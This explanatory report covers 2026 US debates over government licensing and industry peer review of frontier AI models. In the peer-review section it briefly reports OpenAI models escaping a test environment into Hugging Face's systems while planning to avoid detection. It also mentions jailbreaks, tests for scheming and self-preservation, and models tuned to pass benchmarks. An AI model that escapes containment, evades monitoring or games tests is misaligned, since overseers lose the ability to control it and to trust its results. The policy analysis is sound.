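# Industry Peer Review or Government Licensing of Frontier AI Models: Would Either Create an Exclusive Club?

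## What is government licensing of AI models, and why is it said to create a club?

Government licensing of AI models requires a company to get a public authority's approval before it releases a model, or before it operates at all. The United States has no such law, but during 2026 federal officials began to influence when the most capable American models were released and who could use them first. That year, the heads of the leading AI companies also published competing plans for who should check models. Elon Musk proposed that rival developers examine one another's models before release, and others favour an industry-funded standards body. Critics of licensing say that it protects the few companies already able to obtain approval. Whether this criticism also applies to industry-run checks depends on exactly what the critics object to.

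### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. Adam Conner notes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the term is a moving benchmark, because today's frontier models will be ordinary later. Conner puts three American labs clearly in the lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Any scheme for checking frontier models therefore needs a frontier threshold, which is the test score, computing power or revenue above which the scheme covers a model or company.

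A liquor licence is a familiar example of licensing. A restaurant owner who wants to sell wine applies to a local authority, pays a fee, shows that the premises meet the rules and waits, because selling wine without approval is illegal. Where licences are slow or expensive to get, existing holders also gain some protection from newcomers, whether or not anyone intended it. This is a small example of the club effect, a lasting advantage for a few established companies because others cannot realistically obtain the approval, membership or information that the market comes to require. Regulatory capture is a related but more pointed accusation, that companies shape the rules they live under, or the enforcement of those rules, for their own benefit.

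In de facto licensing, no law requires companies to get approval, but in practice they wait for it. The private alternatives differ mainly in who examines the model. In industry peer review, competing companies examine a developer's model before release. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation that does not compete with the developer examines it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, funded and partly run by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

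AI licensing entered American politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it to a Senate subcommittee. He said a new agency should license work on models above a capability threshold and revoke the licences of developers that failed safety standards. Opponents objected that a leading company was asking for a barrier against the competitors behind it. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating risky uses of AI rather than licensing the technology itself.

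### What happened in the United States in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early. Officials would have their access before those partners did, so the general public might wait more than 30 days.

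Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered the order mild. They concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had little desire to regulate a booming industry.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received a letter from the government ten days after the signing. The letter used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

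The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had reported it to the government, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but the government gave no public account of its own. Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that officials explained neither the order nor, later, what had changed to make the model safe. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Londoño (2026) reported in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that Fable returned with tighter guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models.

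By then a second company, OpenAI, was waiting. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". The company said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a briefing from a risk-analysis firm. News of a "green light" from the administration came on 8 July, and the wide release followed. But the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, Axios reported.

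Before that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves chosen which organisations tried their cybersecurity models first. In July, CNBC reported that the government now made that choice, citing two unnamed people. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) includes both that report and the White House's response that participation is voluntary.

The framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official announced this two days later but would not describe the contents or name anyone who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At meetings on 4 August, officials previewed the framework to invited companies and told them it would stay private. The public knows about it only through people with knowledge of those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. It reports that the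 framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access, and even the developer's employees would have limited use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge.

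The framework leaves out open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot recall it or monitor every use. Officials told companies at the preview that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Efforts to get the text released have so far failed. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced on 2 September that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued over its request for the documents. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, and when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared on 13 October. The latest report on its status before December 2026 is The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information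 on AI Testing Framework*, from early November. The White House accord, a voluntary commitment that six companies signed on 29 September, is a separate document.

### Why some analysts call this licensing

On paper, the administration has ruled out licensing. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration had little choice, because a mandatory scheme needs a basis in statute and the order invokes none, as a writer at Just Security points out. Without one, the courts would quickly have blocked the scheme.

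The disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It applies only to section 3, and the directive against Anthropic used export-control powers that come from outside the order. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company pressured to delay a release could not sue under the disclaimer.

Conner argues that the administration created a licensing system through several steps, none of which was enough alone. In a few months it withdrew one company's models, asked another to hold back, helped choose early users and wrote standards that it would not publish. He thinks the action against Anthropic now serves as an implicit threat to every other lab. Londoño reaches a similar conclusion from a libertarian position and calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". After 12 June, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee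 considered it an open question whether the government had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute over military work. He wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the limits on GPT-5.6 settled the question.

GPT-5.6 is also the better evidence for calling this de facto licensing. Anthropic obeyed a legal order about models already on sale, which looks more like a product recall than a refused licence. OpenAI complied with a request to hold back a finished model and released it widely only after talks with officials, which is de facto licensing in the plain sense of the term. Conner infers that OpenAI acted out of fear, but Altman later told CNBC that the talks had been "a very productive process". Two episodes in one summer are also limited evidence of a system. Still, a company planning its next launch would be rash to treat the government's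 consent as optional.

### The club charge against licensing

The first part of the charge is that approval would be expensive. A developer that submits a model needs people to run tests, secure the model during the review, answer officials' questions and negotiate over the answers. The questions may be detailed; the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for this work. Startups and open-source developers would face a much steeper climb, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

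The delay caused by a licensing review may cost a company more than the staff needed to handle it. In *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote that a lab earns back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months when the model is among the best available, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball is a former White House AI adviser who disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI. If that period lasts four months, a review that delays the launch by 30 days while competitors keep working uses up about a quarter of it. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes it harder to run the review while development continues. A company with several products and large reserves can absorb the loss more easily than a challenger with one model.

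Cost is a weaker objection for companies far from the frontier. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Developers outside it would not have to pay for a review, but a company about to cross the threshold for the first time would, and that company is also the most likely to threaten the leaders.

The second part concerns official discretion. Writing in June, Ball believed that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval, and he expected officials to refuse every request until some standard existed. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the process an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted from Politico. Without a written standard, approval depends on access to officials, which a lab with thirty employees might struggle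 to get. Anthropic got its models back through private talks with the White House, and Londoño stresses that the informal process gave it nothing to appeal against.

Discretion also leaves room for favouritism. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but drew no such order, and he asks whether the same phone call about GPT-5.5 would have had the same effect. Conner says the system permits a president to hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested, though he does not allege that this has happened. The Amazon tip raises a related worry, because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and builds its own AI models. Whatever Amazon's motives, its report led to the withdrawal of a product without any public finding.

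Yet the two companies that officials held back in June were both market leaders, so official discretion has so far hurt the supposed members of the club. Good relations with the government help a company when officials have discretion, and large companies usually have better ones. But Anthropic received an order that no small developer did, despite its size.

The last part of the charge is that companies have unequal knowledge of the rules, and the 2026 framework is most vulnerable on this point. A company that has seen the framework can design its tests and schedule its launch around it, while others must guess. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the administration's conversations, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation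 framework*, counted a variety of smaller companies among those at the preview. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that firms not briefed by officials may decline to volunteer because they know too little about what they would be volunteering for.

Outsiders cannot easily learn the standard from past decisions either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish reports on the models it reviewed. Officials told CAISI to pause the reports while the administration put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Developers may ask the government whether a particular model is covered, but the benchmark used to decide is classified.

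On 9 September, 28 organisations made this complaint to President Trump in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They wrote that a confidential framework "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs". They warned that if only the largest companies saw it, it might distort the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench the largest labs' models. They did not oppose reviews and accepted that national security could justify withholding some passages, but they demanded that the framework be published. They gave reasons for their prediction but no example of a developer that had lost business, and several had already criticised the policy separately, including the Center for American Progress and the free-market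 R Street Institute. Their agreement is still some evidence for the complaint, because they disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports two opposing views of whether their exemption from federal review helps open-weight developers. One is that it helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders. The other is that it hurts open-weight developers, because customers drift towards closed models that look "government-approved", a status the exempt developers have no way to obtain. If banks, hospitals and public agencies come to treat a federal review as a mark of quality, open-weight developers will lose those customers, but if buyers ignore the review, the exemption will save developers time and money.

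### The case for a power to block releases

Supporters of licensing worry about the damage a single release could do. Sexton argues that the most powerful models could help attackers build biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Because a lab can leave a voluntary system at any time, he proposes mandatory vetting and would bar the public release of any model that fails.

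Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Axios likens the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. On the day Anthropic lost its own models to a government veto, it issued a statement supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Critics of such plans suspect regulatory capture, since a company with Anthropic's resources could pass a review that would stop a smaller one. That suspicion is partly fair, but commercial advantage doesn't fully explain why Anthropic asked for a rule-bound veto just after being subjected to one.

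Sexton's more detailed scheme would cover any lab releasing a frontier model in the United States, with the frontier defined by the volume of training and by capability. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first. Decisions to block or release a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible, and evaluators would publish as much as they could. He would also require the process to be "pro-competitive", meaning not so onerous that it deters responsible competition.

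Sexton considers two bodies that could do the work and finds drawbacks in both. CAISI could do it directly, with clear authority and easier access to classified information. But new models appear every few months and government agencies can take years to decide, and a veto inside the executive branch would invite the kind of White House interference that he sees in the Fable order. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, which draft legislation calls independent verification organisations. They would be further removed from politics, but the labs would pay them, so they might approve models without proper scrutiny. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide in advance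 whether a model should be released at all.

Either version needs money. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to carry out the administration's own AI plan, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million. Funding affects competition as well as safety, because an understaffed examiner makes companies wait, which is hardest on those with the least money.

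A licensing law of this kind would address much of the complaint that licensing creates a club. Published standards would remove the advantage of having attended the briefings. Written reasons and a right of appeal would limit officials' discretion. Even Londoño, who thinks an approval system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would be a mistake for AI, concedes that a formal process offers predictability and oversight that the improvised one lacks. The cost of approval would be harder for a law to remove. Sexton makes fair competition one of his criteria but proposes no way to secure it, such as public money for a small applicant's tests.

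## How would rival AI labs review one another's models?

Elon Musk proposed industry peer review in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026. Musk runs SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so his company would both review other labs' models and have its own reviewed.

### Musk's proposal

Musk asked the leading AI companies to hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and to give competitors a week or two of early access to new models so that "competitors can keep each other honest". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, the government would act only if a company was not working to fix a flagged problem. Musk wanted to begin "immediately" and thought even six months was a long delay.

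He argues that competitors would make better reviewers than officials because they know more about the technology. Someone in government who "isn't driving the frontier of AI," he said, would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. The complaint has some basis, since officials spent the summer of 2026 asking companies to hold back models without publishing a standard. But a government can hire people with technical knowledge, and its testing unit, CAISI, exists for that purpose. Many of the people best able to find a flaw in a new model also work for companies that would profit from its delay.

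Musk described his plan more fully in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. He said every AI company has a test harness, a set of tests it runs on a model to see whether the model will help build biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. Under his plan, each company would run its harness on the other companies' models. The News International's *Elon Musk’s bold AI safety idea* (2026) quotes him as calling this "probably the best thing we can do to ensure our safety".

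*马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, 李's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, includes a partial transcript of the session. In it, Musk argues that outside tests would find more because developers who write their own tests and mark their own results always miss something, much as authors stop seeing the errors in their own manuscripts. He also worried that developers tune their models to familiar benchmarks, so that a model learns to pass the test without becoming safer. Using several unfamiliar test harnesses would make such tuning harder.

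Musk presented peer review as a first step that government regulation might follow. In July he also endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a regulator run jointly by the public and private sectors, according to the interview summary *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In September he said that Congress might eventually create a regulator, but that peer review was the quickest thing to start. He compared it to the film industry's adoption of its own ratings under the threat of government censorship. The comparison is loose, because film ratings come from a board under the studios' trade association, not from rival studios.

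### How other labs responded

Other AI leaders responded with general goodwill and plans of their own. In June, before Musk's interview, OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department but not to require approval of models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). In October he told Vanity Fair that AI companies had a "window" in which to band together. In the same interview, he called Musk a "bully" but said he would "of course" work with him (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*). Musk had been equally willing in July to set aside their quarrel, which they were also pursuing in court. Neither statement commits OpenAI to giving xAI an unreleased model.

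Shortly before the September summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier capabilities and for evaluation by third parties rather than competitors. Musk reposted Amodei's essay and commented that Amodei was right. He then clarified that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper.

Within a week of the Economist interview, people inside the labs wrote a letter asking for tools built with international coordination. Fortune (2026) explained that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules, because no company can credibly slow down alone. The letter concerned the pace of AI development, a much larger matter than a two-week test, but a rival lab examining a competitor's model would still not be neutral in the sense they meant.

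Musk also wanted Chinese developers to take part. He told The Economist that labs should report the risks they found to both Washington and Beijing, according to IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026). *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought the two countries' presidents were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI agreement when they met that September. Labs could in principle exchange access without a treaty, but an American company would hesitate to give a Chinese competitor access to its best unreleased model after the US government used export controls against Anthropic in June.

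By early December 2026, no lab had announced giving a competitor an unreleased model under the plan. xAI could have gone first, because a lab can offer rivals its own model for testing without first getting their agreement. xAI's record on disclosure was weak. According to Fortune (2025), it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a frontier model, and said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

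### One release, step by step

Musk has described peer review in interviews, not in a written set of rules. To see which rules are missing, suppose a lab plans to launch a new model on 1 March.

By about 15 February the lab would have to tell its competitors that the model was ready. Musk has not specified which models the review would cover. In the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's (2026) account of the July interview, review applies before the launch of a "much more advanced model", but in September he spoke of models in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models within one month that summer, so under a rule covering every release, each would have to examine three competitors' models at about the same time as it prepared its own. A rule covering only large advances would need a frontier threshold, and a developer that applied the threshold itself could avoid review by describing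 its model as a modest update.

He has also been vague about who would take part. In September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies, but gave no criteria for admitting other developers. How developers qualify is also a question for the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry association.

The competitors would then get access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. An ordinary API does not reveal a model's trained parameters or training data. It may also hide the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which could be a serious gap. To explain his worry, Musk cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He said the models' written reasoning showed them planning to avoid detection.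 A reviewer who saw only the finished answers might have missed this.

Reviewers would also need to know whether the model's safeguards were on or off during testing. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while testing with them off shows what it could do if someone broke through them, as the technique that Amazon reported in June was said to do with Anthropic's safeguards. The developer might also keep changing the model during the review, and then outsiders couldn't be sure that the version on sale was the one that passed.

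Testing under Musk's version of review would last one or two weeks, while the federal framework allows officials up to 30 days. The shorter period would delay the developer less, but it would leave less time for slow work such as checking with biologists whether a model's instructions would succeed in a laboratory. The companies also have no common standard for passing, so two labs could get similar results from similar tests and disagree about whether those results justify a delay.

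Suppose that on 24 February one reviewer concludes that the model gives usable help with a biological weapon. The reviewer would presumably tell the developer privately first, since under Musk's plan reviewers go public when the developer fails to solve the problem. Musk has not specified how much evidence an objection needs, or whether one reviewer can raise the alarm when four others have found nothing.

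The developer now has five days. It could retrain the model, add a filter that blocks the dangerous requests, postpone the launch or reply that the reviewer is wrong. It probably could not retrain and retest the model before 1 March. Musk's plan provides no arbitrator if the two companies disagree, so the launch goes ahead unless the developer decides to stop it.

At that point competitors could announce that they consider the model unsafe. Musk expects this threat to work because "the legal liability would be enormous" if the company released the model anyway and someone came to harm. A public warning would make it hard for the developer to claim that it had not known of the danger. But the reviewer also takes a legal risk, because a company that loses sales to a false accusation may sue.

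The last resort is a complaint to the government, but Musk has not said which agency would receive it or what power that agency would use. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is an example of government action without the earlier steps. Musk's procedure would have been better in one respect, because peer review would have sent Amazon's finding to Anthropic first and given it a chance to answer.

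A review in the fortnight before a model goes on sale would also miss dangers that arise while its developer is still testing it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

### The 2025 trial between OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest thing to a real trial came in the early summer of 2025, a year before Musk's interview, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to customers. The companies ran the tests through APIs, and each relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, that would have interfered.

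Anthropic looked mainly for bad tendencies. Its researchers put the models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users and endorse their mistaken beliefs, help with serious misuse, act to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. They concluded that o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter.

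OpenAI tested whether Claude models would resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts, refrain from scheming, and keep to their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but less well than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. They declined to answer as many as 70% of the factual questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but were also wrong more often.

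A common pass mark would be hard to agree on, because a lab that fears false information could see that 70% as admirable caution, while a lab that sells a research assistant could see it as a sign that the product doesn't work. Ranking the two companies directly is also unreliable, because each built its tests around its own models and knew those models better.

The exercise showed that competitors can run each other's safety tests and publish criticism without a regulator forcing them to. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models matched or beat its own, which is hard to explain as commercial sabotage. But neither company had much to gain or lose. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch, and no one had to settle a dispute against a deadline. The companies also did not reveal any unreleased products. By the time the findings appeared, OpenAI had launched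 GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, neither of which the exercise covered.

Sharing models before release did not become routine afterwards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which the industry founded in 2023. As of July 2026, its members still did not share unreleased models with one another, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and xAI was not a member.

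### Protecting trade secrets

A company that lets competitors test an unreleased model risks having it copied by distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Competitors would also learn from a week of ordinary testing how good the model is at programming, how fast it runs and roughly when it will launch, and they could adjust their own prices and schedules in response.

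At the All-In Summit, an interviewer raised the danger of theft, and Musk replied that everything done through a test harness is recorded, so the logs should make distillation easy to spot. This is a reasonable answer to large-scale copying, because distillation usually takes many more requests than a safety test, and requests on ordinary subjects would stand out in a test about biological weapons. Logs do much less to prevent the second kind of loss, because an engineer who has legitimately watched a competitor's model solve a hard problem will remember it, and no log will record what the engineer later tells colleagues.

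Logs expose the reviewer's secrets too. If the developer can read every request, it can read the competitor's safety tests and train its model to pass them. Musk suggested making the test tools open source, which would let more companies take part and remove any advantage in seeing the questions early. But it would also make it easier for developers to tune their models to the tests, a problem that was one of his reasons for wanting outside tests. Tests for weapons knowledge may also contain material that nobody should publish. One compromise would be to publish the software that runs the tests and keep some of the questions secret.

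OpenAI and Anthropic have already disagreed about the difference between testing a rival's model and using it. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because, Anthropic said, OpenAI staff had broken terms that forbid customers from building competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, and the companies published their joint exercise later that month. So they could keep safety testing separate from a commercial dispute, at least for models already public.

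Labs could use stricter arrangements for unreleased models. Reviewers could work in a secure environment that the developer controls, much as the federal framework reportedly requires for official reviews. Each lab could assign the work to a small team that has no part in product development and may pass on only safety findings. Companies planning a merger use separate teams of this kind to keep commercially sensitive information from spreading before the deal closes, partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. These precautions would make review more expensive, especially for a small lab.

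### Would a reviewer be honest?

Suppose that a reviewer has finished testing a competitor's model and must decide whether to object. Let G be what the reviewer gains if the launch slips, mainly customers who would otherwise have left for the new model. Let R be what it loses if the competitor later retaliates, for example by objecting to the reviewer's own next model. Finally, let p be the probability that the new model causes a serious accident, and L the part of the damage that would fall on the reviewer, through lost public trust or harsh new rules for the whole industry. If an objection would stop the launch, the reviewer gains G and avoids an expected loss of pL, at a cost of R. It objects when

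G + pL > R

or, put another way, when p is greater than (R − G) / L. A disinterested examiner would also have some level of risk above which it objected, but that level would depend on the harm to the public and the cost of delay. The reviewer's level depends on G and R, and neither has anything to do with how dangerous the model is.

The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. L is 1,000 throughout, and a disinterested examiner would object to any model with more than a 5% chance of a serious accident.

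| Invented case | G | R | Reviewer objects when p exceeds | Model with a 1% risk | Model with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced incentives | 10 | 60 | 5% | Silent | Objects |
| Large gain from delay | 80 | 60 | No minimum | Objects (false alarm) | Objects |
| Heavy retaliation | 10 | 210 | 20% | Silent | Silent (missed danger) |

When its incentives are balanced, the reviewer happens to behave as a disinterested examiner would. When delaying a rival's model is worth 80, it objects even to a safe model, because the gain exceeds the loss from retaliation. When it would lose 210 to retaliation, it approves the dangerous model, because objecting is worth only 110. If its competitor would lose as much, each company approves the other's models, even dangerous ones.

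There is reason to think that both G and R are substantial in practice. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely watched index, and Musk expected the next Grok within three to four weeks, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). When competitors are that close, a two-week delay takes up at least half the time until the next release and may decide who leads. Retaliation is also possible outside the review, because the labs depend on each other in other ways. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's computing infrastructure. Zimmermann's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that when an X user suggested in July that Musk could "kill" Anthropic, Musk replied that he would never cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly. Even with that assurance, Anthropic would have to consider its supplier before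 publicly calling a Grok model unsafe.

Because Musk's plan doesn't oblige anyone to delay a launch, an objection may also fail. If it has an even chance of success, the reviewer can expect only half of G and half of pL. In the balanced case, a reviewer that objected to the model with a 10% risk would then gain 55 and lose 60, so an honest warning would leave it worse off. Having several reviewers can make this worse. All the competitors benefit when one of them objects, but the retaliation falls on the one that objected, so each has a reason to wait for another to object.

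Under the same formula, reviewers are harsh on newcomers. A small developer examines few models and supplies its competitors with little, so it can barely retaliate. Suppose R is 5 and delaying the newcomer's launch is worth only 2 to the reviewer, since the newcomer has few customers to lose. The reviewer still objects to a model with a 1% risk, because 2 plus 10 is more than 5. In the balanced case, it would pass the same model from a large lab. Established labs acting on these incentives would be lenient with one another and strict with challengers, even if none of them intended to form a club.

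Defenders of peer review can reply that the labs would review one another repeatedly. A lab that raises a false alarm in March may face one itself in June, and its competitors may stop believing it or shut it out of the arrangement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that honest review is worth 10 to a lab in each future round, and that the lab gives each round 90% of the weight of the one before. The future rounds are then worth 90 in total, so a false alarm that gained 80 but ended the arrangement would leave the lab worse off. If the weight is 80%, the future rounds are worth only 40, and the lab would benefit from raising the false alarm.

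The weight labs give the future therefore matters, and the AI race may reduce it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies and policymakers who fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. A company that expects the race to be decided in the next year or two has less reason to protect its reputation for afterward. Repeated reviews can also sustain the wrong kind of cooperation. Over several rounds, two labs may learn that if one keeps quiet about the other's problems, the other will do the same. Accounting firms that once reviewed one another were suspected of this too. Outsiders could not tell from a long run of approvals whether the models were safe or the reviewers were going easy on each other.

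The other part of the reply is that an accident at one lab hurts them all. After the Hugging Face break-in, some members of Congress called for tighter regulation of AI models, including those of companies that had nothing to do with it. If the reviewer's share of the damage (L) rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the reviewer in the heavy-retaliation case gains 310 and loses 210 by warning about the dangerous model, so it gives the warning. Shared risk is therefore a good remedy for leniency, but it doesn't reduce false alarms, because a reviewer that gains more from delay than it loses from retaliation will object however large L is.

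Discouraging false alarms requires a greater penalty for unfounded objections than for sound ones, so someone must be able to tell them apart. Musk's suggestion of open test tools would help. If a reviewer had to hand over the exact test and the model's answers, the developer and the other reviewers could repeat the test within days, and a company that kept producing results nobody else could reproduce would lose credibility. This would work well for a claim that a particular request gets past a safeguard, but less well where the labs agree about what the model did and disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

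## What other forms of industry self-regulation are proposed or under way?

When labs agree about what a model did but disagree about how much danger is acceptable, someone has to set a pass mark. Musk's plan assigns no one to do this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would give the job to a standards body funded by the AI industry and overseen by the federal government. Mark Thomas, a legal researcher, proposes that Congress make membership in such a body compulsory. The White House accord of September 2026 lets each company set its own pass mark and asks it to hire an outside auditor. No lab tests another's model under the last three arrangements, though people often confuse them with review by rivals.

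### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposed a private organisation modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, in an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. AI companies would provide most of the organisation's funding. Hassabis expects it to need a lot of money, because it would have to hire leading engineers and pay for computing power for large-scale tests. It would write the test procedures itself and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that bear on national security.

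The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". A lab with such a model would submit it up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skill in hacking and biology, attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and signs of deception. After release, the lab and the body would work together on any critical weakness found. The federal framework has the same 30-day limit, so this review would save a lab no time compared with a review by officials.

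At first, the labs would help write the tests. Later, the body would build its own and keep them secret so developers could not tune their models to the questions. A neutral tester can keep tests secret more easily than a rival, whose tests would show up in the developer's logs.

In the first stage, a lab would submit its model voluntarily, and only the lab could delay or stop the release, even after a bad result. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it came from or whether its weights were open. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

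In that second stage, the plan would work much like licensing, since a model could not be sold without approval. The main difference is that a private body under federal oversight would examine the models. A private body cannot ban a product on its own authority, so Congress or an agency with suitable powers would have to impose the requirement. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough, or how a lab could appeal.

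Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, criticised this gap. He understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). He also asked for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

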